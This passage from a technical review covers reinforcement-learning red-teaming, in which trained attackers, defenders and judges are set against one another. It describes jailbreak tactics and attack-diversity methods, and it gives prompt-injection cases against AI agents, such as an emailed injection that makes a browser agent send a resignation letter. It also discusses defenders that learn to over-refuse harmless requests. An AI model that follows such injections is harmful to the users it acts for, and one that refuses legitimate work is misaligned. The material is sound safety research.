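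The attackers worked well against defenders and on requests they hadn't trained on. Removing a model's refusals did not automatically make it a good attacker, so attackers still need training. The co-trained defenders were competitive with earlier methods on safety and kept their general abilities. This is useful evidence for GRPO because Paulus and colleagues had found it unstable for joint training and used DPO instead. But AdvGRPO also starts with a pre-trained attacker and alternates the updates, so dense rewards may not fully explain its success. GRPO also tended to make the attacks less varied, and two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve the problem.

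### A judge that learns too

All of these judges stay fixed while the other models change. In *TriPlay-RL* (January 2026), Tan, Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed judge can't provide reliable rewards for long, because harm depends on context and lacks the clear winning condition of a board game. They train the judge as a third player, updating the attacker, defender and judge in turn with GRPO.

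The defender's reward has three levels. A reply that contains a safety risk earns −1, a simple refusal earns 0, and a safe reply that offers useful guidance earns +1. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, gives full marks for flatly refusing a harmful prompt. With the three-level reward, blanket refusal earns less than safe guidance even if the training data contains no harmless prompts. The starting data consisted of 1,800 prompts, made by combining 200 harmful requests from HarmBench with nine disguising techniques. A defender trained this way could still learn to deflect harmless requests politely, because the judge would give those replies +1 even though they would annoy the user.

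The attacker has to fool several defenders at once, including models from the Llama and ChatGLM families, so a trick that works on only one earns less reward. The attacker also gets a reward if another language model classifies the prompt as keeping the original meaning and aim, and a penalty for repeating earlier attacks.

With the three-level reward, the judge must distinguish refusals from useful guidance as well as safe replies from unsafe ones. It learns from prompts and replies that the other two players produced. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, then other models vote on whether it is helpful, and the majority label becomes the judge's target. The judge therefore learns to imitate a panel of models on current attacks. This should make weaknesses peculiar to the judge harder to exploit, but a mistake shared by most of the panel will end up in the training labels.

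Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and scored the attackers with GPT-5.2, which was not part of the training loop. After 16 iterations of 200 steps, the largest attacker's success rate had risen from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B, from 60% to 90% against a reasoning-tuned Llama, and from 13% to 32% against a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After ten iterations, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench.

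General ability held up well. Across the three model sizes and four tests of coding, science, maths and instruction following, seven scores rose and five fell. The largest fall was 2.2 points, on maths, in the smallest model. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewarding useful guidance helped the defender keep these skills. That is a reasonable guess, but these tests can't detect over-refusal, because they contain no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

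The evidence about the judge is weaker. Its accuracy rose steadily at all three sizes on a set of 3,000 labelled replies. To build that set, Tan and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to produce replies of each of the three types, had a second system label them, and kept only those whose label matched the requested type. This removed mistakes, but also the ambiguous cases that a defender would exploit. Higher accuracy on clear cases doesn't show that the judge can resist a model that searches for unclear ones. To measure this resistance, a developer could train a second defender against a frozen copy of the first judge and have people rate both defenders' replies.

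### Replacing the opponent with a partner

Many of these exploits exist because one player is rewarded when the other fails. WaltzRL, a method published in October 2025, removes that incentive by training two models to cooperate. One model answers the user, and the other reads its draft and suggests changes when the draft is unsafe or an unjustified refusal. The second model is rewarded when its advice improves the answer, so it gains nothing by changing the request, provoking nonsense or luring its partner into a harmful reply.

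The drawback of having the two models cooperate is that neither looks for new attacks. They learn to handle the prompts in their training data, so someone still has to supply difficult ones. The judge's scores also still determine what counts as an improvement, so the models could settle on answers that score well but that no one else would consider good, and no opponent would be rewarded for exposing them.

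## Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker trained on its own successes tends to stop finding new weaknesses and narrow to a few kinds of attack, a failure called attack collapse. The attacker that kept asking a chatbot about being invisible was an early case. Image generators trained against a critic network can collapse in a similar way. The remedies for language models either give the attacker an incentive to vary its attacks or change the target so that old attacks stop working.

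### Why success narrows an attacker

Most attackers that learn by reinforcement maximise some version of

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker, $R(x)$ is the average reward for attack $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, an attacker that repeats one reliable prompt scores as well as one that writes a thousand equally reliable prompts. With the penalty, there is a single best attacker, which Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give as

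$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

This formula allows varied attacks, since every prompt that works keeps some probability. It also preserves the starting model's biases. If the starting model is 100 times as likely to write one attack as another, and both always succeed, the ideal attacker is still 100 times as likely to write the first.

In practice, training tends to produce a narrower range of attacks than this ideal. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues suggest two reasons in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). Training reinforces the first few attacks that work until the attacker writes little else, and neither the reward nor the penalty encourages the attacker to try new ones. PPO and GRPO add to the problem because they train the attacker only on what it currently writes, so an attack it has stopped writing can't earn any reward.

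The simplest fix is a larger $\beta$, but Hong and colleagues found, as Perez and colleagues had, that this produces more varied attacks and fewer successful ones. Hong and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.7 to as high as 2.0. This helped too, but much less than the novelty rewards described below.

### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU measures variety of wording. It scores each attack by how many short word sequences it shares with the attacker's other attacks, then averages the scores, so a lower value means more variety. Embedding similarity measures variety of meaning. An embedding model turns each attack into a vector, and attacks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way.

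Neither measure reliably detects a repeated tactic. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) includes two attacks that both ask for a satirical opinion piece with harmful advice in its title. One concerns violence against protesters, and the other concerns robbing members of a minority. After the opening words they share little vocabulary, and their subjects differ, so both measures would rate them as somewhat varied. But both attacks use satire as the excuse, and a defender that learned to recognize this excuse might resist both. The opposite error is also possible. If one attack puts a request into a story and another translates the same request into a different language, their embeddings may be close although the tactics are different.

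Yun and colleagues found a similar problem with the subjects of attacks. One attacker scored well on cosine distance but kept rewording a request for a private person's home address. They propose a categorical distance, which uses a classifier to assign each attack to a category of harm. The distance between two attacks is 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories. This detects a repeated subject but would miss a single tactic applied to every subject.

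Counting tactics deals with that case. A person or a model labels each attack with its main tactic, and the shares $p_i$ of the tactics give the entropy $H$ and the effective number of tactics $N$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad N=2^H.$$

An attacker that uses five tactics equally often has $N=5$, while one that uses a single tactic 90% of the time and another 10% has $N\approx1.4$. $N$ depends on the list of tactics and on the labeller, which counts any tactic missing from the list as something else.

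### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues add three terms to the attacker's objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\cos}(x)\big].$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score for the target's response $y$, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. The term $-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)$ is an entropy bonus, which pays more for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. With only this bonus added, the best attacker becomes

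$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}.$$

If $\lambda_E$ equals $\beta$, the exponent on the starting model is one half, and the 100-to-1 preference in the earlier example shrinks to 10 to 1. The bonus also makes gibberish more likely, because the starting model assigns it low probability.

The entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the attacker has written before. The two novelty rewards do:

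$$B_{\text{BLEU}}(x)=-\sum_n \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n),\qquad B_{\cos}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

$\mathcal X$ is the set of all attacks written so far in training, $n$ is the length of the word sequences compared, and $\phi$ is the embedding model. An attack earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it, even if it still works. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights need tuning, since a strong novelty reward can outweigh the reward for success.

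The attacker was a 137-million-parameter GPT-2. When the target was another GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the novelty rewards increased variety without reducing success. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they increased both variety and success. The entropy bonus on its own slightly increased variety of meaning and left Self-BLEU unchanged. The Self-BLEU reward improved both measures. All three terms together gave the most variety.

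The result on a safety-trained model is less convincing. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" responses from Llama 2, but the four they print in the main text are harmless questions with confused replies. Llama 2's reply to one question was that a medical career was unrealistic because the user was a language model, and the classifier gave this reply a 94% chance of being toxic. These look like classifier mistakes, and a novelty reward may make them easier to find because it pushes the attacker towards unusual text.

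### Sampling in proportion to reward

A developer can change how the attacker learns from the reward instead of adding terms to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the only three possible attacks had rewards of 4, 4 and 2, a GFlowNet would be trained to write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. An attacker trained only to maximise reward could write the first attack every time.

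The reward must be positive, and it combines success with natural wording:

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb E_y\big[\log p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The probability $p$ comes from a classifier, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply the reward favours successful and natural prompts. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L(x)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

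where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. If the attacker writes a prompt too often for its reward, the loss lowers that prompt's probability, even if the prompt always succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such correction.

For text, as Lee and colleagues note, a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy term, so the ideal attacker is much the same as before. The practical advantage is that the loss applies to any prompt, so the attacker can keep learning from its stored earlier attacks and from text sampled at other temperatures.

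Choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is hard. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts with nearly identical scores for harm but very different scores for naturalness. These scores give the most natural prompt a total reward more than $10^{24}$ times that of either of the others, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would almost never generate those two. They solve this by collecting every prompt from the first stage that meets minimum scores for harm and naturalness, then training the original model to imitate all of them equally. This second stage adds less than 5% to the training time.

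GFlowNets are also unstable, particularly when the reward is noisy, according to Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*. They avoid estimating $Z$ by comparing prompts in pairs. This is possible because, for two prompts $x$ and $x'$, the target condition becomes

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(x')}=\frac{R(x)}{R(x')},$$

and $Z$ cancels. They also mask out unreliable rewards and add a term that keeps the attacker from settling on gibberish. They report stronger and more varied attacks.

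### Setting the variety in advance

A developer can also decide beforehand what kinds of attack to collect. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, build a grid with ten categories of harm on one side and ten styles of attack on the other, such as role-play or appeals to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for its combination. Nothing in the system trains, since ordinary language models do all the work:

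1. The program picks an existing attack at random and a cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the attack to fit the new category, then rewrites it again to fit the new style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target responds, and a judge compares this response with the response to the attack already in the cell. If the new response is more harmful, the new attack takes the cell.

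After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid succeeded against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, 98% succeeded. A simpler version that wrote each attack from scratch did worse, as did one that improved each cell's attack separately. This suggests that attacks that work for one kind of harm are useful starting points for others.

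These rates are for attacks selected by a long search, so they aren't comparable with the ASR of an attacker that writes fresh prompts. The grid also limits the variety, since it has no cell for an attack style that nobody listed. No classifier checks whether the rewritten attack has the style of its cell.

Beutel and colleagues use a language model to generate thousands of attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. For prompt injection, a goal might be to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, and the test checks whether the response does so. A specific test is particularly useful for injections because no general classifier can tell whether an instruction came from the user or from someone else.

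Goals alone didn't prevent repetition, as the two satirical attacks show. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the attacker make five attempts at each goal in training and reward it for making each attempt different in style from the earlier ones. Most of the difference between two attacks' embeddings may come from their subjects, so they first remove the part of each embedding that lies along the directions of the goals:

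$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)P,\qquad R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big).$$

$P$ is the projection onto the directions spanned by the goals in the batch, and $x_T$ is the latest attempt. The attacker's reward multiplies this score by scores for success and brevity, because attackers can otherwise raise their variety score by adding irrelevant text. The comparison covers only attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could reuse the same five styles for every goal.

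The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the jailbreak results, averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Variety is measured by average cosine distance, and success by OpenAI's moderation classifier.

| Attacker | Variety | Style variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
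| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, five attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Generated goals, five attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success rate with novelty rewards varied widely between runs (±42 points), and Beutel and colleagues say that those attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher scores for variety. In the generated tests, their own one-attempt attacker achieved its assigned goal only 15% of the time, and their five-attempt attackers only 3%. These attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier with some other kind of harmful text.

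On prompt injection, the assigned test was the only measure of success, so the attacker couldn't ignore it. The success rate rose from 2% for the prompted attacker to 35% with the style reward, while overall variety fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20.

### Changing the target

All of these methods leave the target unchanged, so the same attacks keep working. Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, updates the target at intervals. A GFlowNet attacker collects successful prompts, and the developer instructs the target to write refusals to them, then trains it on those refusals. The developer then resets the attacker to its original weights, empties its store of earlier attacks, and starts again. The default is five rounds, after which the variety of attacks stopped growing.

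The formula for the ideal attacker shows why patching works. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, it multiplies the probability of an attack that always succeeds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to one that always fails. After the patch in the earlier example, only the rare attack keeps this factor. It was 100 times less likely than the common attack and is now about 220 times more likely.

This method trains in rounds and resets the attacker between them, which stops it from returning to its earlier attacks. The developer keeps the prompts from every round, and Yun and colleagues train the final defender on the whole collection to avoid a bias towards the latest attacks. SEAS, described earlier, got better results from training in stages than from pooling the data, so the best way to use the collection remains unsettled. The patches added only about 6% to the training time.

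Self-play continuously patches the defender's weaknesses. For the tactic count mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o label about 250 attacks from the end of each run, using tactics that other researchers had compiled from real users' jailbreaks. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks wrapped the request in a detailed context, and the effective number of tactics was 1.9. With self-play, the effective number was 4.6, and the most common tactics were playing down the request (29.8%), supplying a context (27.6%) and implying the harm without stating it (24.4%).

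That is a clear improvement, but three tactics still account for over 80% of the self-play attacks. The gap was smaller on harmless seeds, where entropies of 2.29 and 1.71 correspond to about 4.9 and 3.3 effective tactics.

Measured by embeddings, self-play seems mainly to preserve variety the model already had. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of the attacker trained alone, but only about 4% more varied than those of the untrained model (0.866 against 0.832). Liu and colleagues also report that the trained attacks had a higher perplexity under the untrained model than its own attacks did (24.74 against 8.62). They interpret this as a sign of novel strategies, but odd wording would also raise perplexity.

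### Does variety make the defender safer?

The most direct evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who trained the same defenders on attacks from different sources. They trained each defender on 1,024 attacks paired with refusals, then tested it on new attacks from all six sources. The table gives the percentage of attacks resisted. The first column averages four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The second is for a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on attacks found against the smallest Qwen model.

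| Source of the training attacks | Four small models | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.6 | – |
| Prompted attacker | 52.3 | 71.8 |
| Attacker fine-tuned on existing attacks | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 81.5 | 66.6 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9 | 64.3 |
| GFlowNet | 91.0 | 70.5 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7 | 99.3 |

The novelty reward made almost no difference to the small defenders. Their 1.4-point gain is well within the variation between runs. Attacks from the prompted and fine-tuned attackers helped little, probably because few of the attacks worked. The defender seems to need successful attacks that exploit different weaknesses.

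Transfer to larger models shows this even more clearly. On five of nine larger models, training on the GFlowNet's prompts gave worse results than training on prompts from the prompted attacker. Training on the prompts from Active Attacks raised all nine above 97%.

A cross-play test supports this. About 31% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, while only 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded against a defender trained on Active Attacks prompts. The 31-point gap is substantial, although the two rates come from different defenders. Yun and colleagues present the result as a more than 400-fold improvement, but a ratio with a denominator so close to zero is nearly meaningless.

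The near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because the test attacks include those of Active Attacks itself, and Llama Guard 2, the classifier that supplied the attackers' reward, also scored the main tests. The training pairs contained only refusals, and over-refusal would not show up in the six tests of knowledge and reasoning on which Yun and colleagues found little change. One of their sample attacks is only a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race, and a defender that learns to refuse such questions has become less useful.

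Other studies give weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues report that training on attacks from their GFlowNet made targets more robust to other reinforcement-learning attackers without harming other skills. Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks improved resistance to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the same search. In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues and Beutel and colleagues measured only the attacks, so their gains in variety are not evidence that defenders became safer.

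In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet on three of their five models it gave the lowest ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 31.6% without hidden reasoning and 51.0% with it. The version without hidden reasoning also answered fewer harmless prompts (89.2% against 94.8%), a milder form of the over-refusal seen in the Llama models. Varied attacks may therefore do more to help the defender tell harmful prompts from harmless ones than to help it resist attacks. But hidden reasoning changes the defender as well as the attacks, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would train identical defenders on two sets of attacks with equal success rates but different numbers of tactics.

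The 2024 results are now mainly useful as descriptions of methods because developers have long since replaced the target models, which included GPT-2, Dolly, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. Beutel and colleagues' attackers produced more varied attacks than those trained with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards. Active Attacks improved on the GFlowNet it started from, and Stable-GFlowNet addresses the instability of the original GFlowNet training. DACE, a later method, rewards variety in tactics. Rainbow Teaming's grid is harder to rank because Yun and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

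## Joint training for AI agents and production models

Most of the defenders described so far are chatbots, and the attacker plays their user. An AI agent also reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and it can act on what it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation instead.

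### What the attacker controls and what counts as success

To train an attacker for this setting, a developer needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see, what it can change and what it is trying to achieve. Without one, the attacker might learn attacks that no outsider could carry out, such as rewriting the format of the agent's search tool, and the defender would then train against attacks it will never face in deployment.

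Wallace and colleagues let their attacker, GPT-Red, change either a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a few unimportant files. It can't change files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. Programs and language-model judges reject attacks that break the rules, and a rejected attack earns no reward. GPT-Red can try out drafts on the defender, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, along with the probability of each token. Few real attackers would have this much information.

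An attack on an agent usually counts as successful when the agent takes an action, such as sending private data to a stranger or deleting a directory. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) object to tests that use only openly harmful goals, because a model may refuse such a goal because it recognises the harm, yet still follow other instructions in text that it should treat as data. Their tests use harmless goals. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the injection tries to make the agent record health readings with an unrelated tool. They add that harmless steps can combine into an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

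An agent that gave up whenever it read something suspicious would never be hijacked, but anyone able to send it an email could stop it from working. The defender's reward therefore has to depend on finishing the user's task as well as on ignoring the injection. Harmless seeds serve the same purpose in chatbot training.

### From the Atlas loop to GPT-Red

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a frontier language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. While reasoning, the attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator and get back a full record of what the agent would have thought and done. It could revise the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released one to all Atlas users. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens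 or hundreds of steps. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the idea by training the attacker and its defenders at the same time. Wallace and colleagues adapted tasks from their ordinary training, including web research, email, calendars and coding. In each exchange, the software chooses a defender, a point where third-party text could enter the task, and a goal for the attacker. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file, tries it on the defender and edits it. The software then inserts the final version into the task, and the defender continues. In a trial with a fixed attacker, repeatedly revising one attack succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

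The two sides' rewards are typically not exact opposites. GPT-Red is rewarded for reaching its goal within the rules, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the injection and completing the task. If the agent ignores the injection but botches the task, neither is rewarded. Direct injections are closer to a zero-sum game. The developer's message sets a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker is rewarded if the rule is broken and the defender if it holds. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The software rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

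GPT-Red trains against many defenders. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to probe each one's particular weaknesses. They trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tested each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. TriPlay-RL also uses several defenders, but it rewards prompts that fool all of them, which should favour general attacks over tailored ones.

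GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say it used roughly as much compute as reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model, and they call it the largest published safety run. They give no absolute figure, so outsiders can't check the claim. For comparison, a Self-RedTeam run took a few hours on four GPUs.

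### Two stages

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside its training partners. Once that training had finished, according to OpenAI's announcement, the company used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red was no longer learning by then, so the two models did not co-evolve. OpenAI can release GPT-5.6 while keeping GPT-Red in-house, which is one of the reasons Paulus and colleagues gave for using separate models.

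The two stages provide different evidence about joint training. Wallace and colleagues compared learning attackers with frozen ones using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender, which trained together with its attacker. They did not do the same for GPT-5.6, for example by comparing it with a copy trained on attacks from an ordinary GPT-5.5. They compared it only with earlier GPT models, which differ from it in many other ways. GPT-5.6's scores are good evidence that a strong attacker's output makes useful training data, but only indirect evidence for joint training.

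Across several releases, the process looks more like slow round-based training. OpenAI trained successive production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. It then trained GPT-Red against a suite of those models.

### How GPT-5.6 scored

All the results in the table below come from OpenAI, though the press published two of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a success rate for a set of "stronger" injections, and MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* gives one for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. The rates are the share of attacks that succeeded.

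| Attacks | GPT-5.6 | Earlier model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | – | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark | One-sixth of the earlier model's failures | Best production model four months earlier | OpenAI's announcement |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in a copy of a public contest | Under 4% | Higher for each model tested, from GPT-5.3 on | Wallace and colleagues |
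| "Stronger" injections | About 3.8% | – | The Decoder |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | Over 90% (GPT-5) | MIT Technology Review |
| Held-out indirect injections | 11% to just under 50% | – | Wallace and colleagues |
| Human-written attacks from the same contest | 0% | – | Wallace and colleagues |

The Decoder's 3.8% may be the same result as the "under 4%" in the contest copy, but neither source confirms this.

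The held-out sets are the hardest of these tests. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all agentic coding tasks. They warn that ambiguous or mislabelled cases can keep any model from a perfect score, so some of the failures may be mistakes in the tests. Selecting strong attacks also makes the attack success rates higher than a typical attacker would achieve. Even so, GPT-5.6's failure rate on these sets is far above 0.05%.

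Most of these rates are also for single attempts, and The Decoder points out that an attacker can make hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.8% chance each time would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. On some tasks every attempt will fail, which lowers these odds, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise them.

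OpenAI says that general capabilities were unaffected and that GPT-5.6 did not gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim. GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than in other areas, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is poor at attacks that require several exchanges with the target.

OpenAI published the promised paper in the same month as the announcement, but it keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody else can rerun the model's attacks. Kurakin and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since most researchers withhold adaptive attackers for fear of misuse. Their own attacker is a swarm of language-model agents that share notes while searching for injections. They tested it on four versions of Gemini, with the safeguards outside the model turned off, and on several open-weight models.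 It found successful attacks even against models that had seemed robust on public tests. Attacks transferred from the public contest arena had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The study did not include GPT-5.6, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figures, but it is a good reason not to read much into the 0% success rate of human-written contest attacks against GPT-5.6.

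### ARLAS: injections into web pages

Two smaller projects include some of the comparisons that are missing for GPT-5.6. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, which trains an attacker and a web agent together. At each step, the attacker reads the current page and writes an injection, which the software inserts at a random line. The agent, which has been given invented private details such as a password, then chooses an action. If the action contains any of those details, the software counts a leak and ends the episode.

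| How the episode ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, but both players lose in the last row. The attacker gains nothing by merely stopping the agent's work, so the rule keeps it focused on leaks. But this also gives the attacker no reason to look for injections that sabotage the task, so the agent gets little practice against them.

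*AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains its agent in a simulated web produced by a fixed model, instead rewards the attacker for sabotage. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent completes a task on the clean page and fails it after the injection. The clean run matters because web agents often fail even when they are not attacked. The best Gemma-based ARLAS agent completed only 56% of unseen tasks with no attack, so an attacker rewarded for every failure would often be rewarded for the agent's own mistakes.

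The starting models were poor at both roles, so Wang, Li and colleagues first trained them to imitate successful episodes produced by larger models. They then ran 15 iterations of GRPO. The agent faced attackers drawn at random from all earlier iterations to limit forgetting, while the attacker faced only the latest agent.

On unseen tasks, the final attacker obtained private details from the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agent in 55% of episodes and from the final agent in 37%. The agent's task completion rate during these attacks rose from 15% to 33%. Without an attack it rose from 38% to 56%, but 12 of those 18 percentage points came from the imitation phase. The attacker improved faster than the agent between iterations five and fifteen, as the leak rate rose from 24% to 37% when each agent faced the attacker from the same iteration.

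The results for Qwen3 14B were worse. Qwen rarely leaked anything at the start, so there was little to improve, but the final attacker, its strongest opponent, succeeded in 12% of episodes against the original agent and 17% against the trained one.

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a Gemma agent against a fixed language model that searched for better injections. Against the final ARLAS attacker, this agent leaked in 39% of episodes and the ARLAS agent leaked in 34%. The gap is small, and the test favours ARLAS because the attacker came from ARLAS training. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of injections in tasks such as banking and travel, ARLAS cut the attack success rate from 6.3% to 5.4% on Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% on Qwen. These gains are too small to show much wider robustness.

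### AgentSafeEvo: the attacker builds the task

The ARLAS attacker can only add text to pages that someone else supplies. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies, so it can try attacks that ARLAS can't. Examples are a tool description that exaggerates what a result proves, a false claim that contains no instruction, and a user who pretends to have authorisation. The attacker and defender both start as Qwen3-8B. The attacker first learns from about 10,000 adversarial tasks, which Gemini 3 Flash made by altering ordinary ones, and about 10,000 harmless tasks.

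A judge reads everything the defender did. The defender earns +1 for staying safe and −1 otherwise, plus +1 for completing the legitimate part of the request and −1 otherwise. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns the full 2. The defender attempts each task eight times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

The attacker could exploit this by building impossible tasks. If the tools never return the information that the defender needs, a safe defender scores 0 every time instead of 2, and the attacker gains reward without attacking anything. The attacker's instructions require solvable tasks, but no reward term enforces this. Because all eight rewards are equal, the defender learns nothing from such a task.

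AgentSafeEvo reduces the problem by giving more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. For each group of five tasks built from the same seed, the weight on task $i$ is

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's eight rewards, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the five standard deviations and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the five values are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The weights multiply the advantages of both models. An impossible task can still earn the attacker a positive advantage, but it now counts for half as much.

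The table shows what each part adds. Agent-SafetyBench and MSB measure attack success, in percent, across many kinds of agent risk. ALFWorld measures accuracy on planning in a simulated household, and ToolHop on questions that need several tools.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MSB | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 60.4 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0 | 38.6 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
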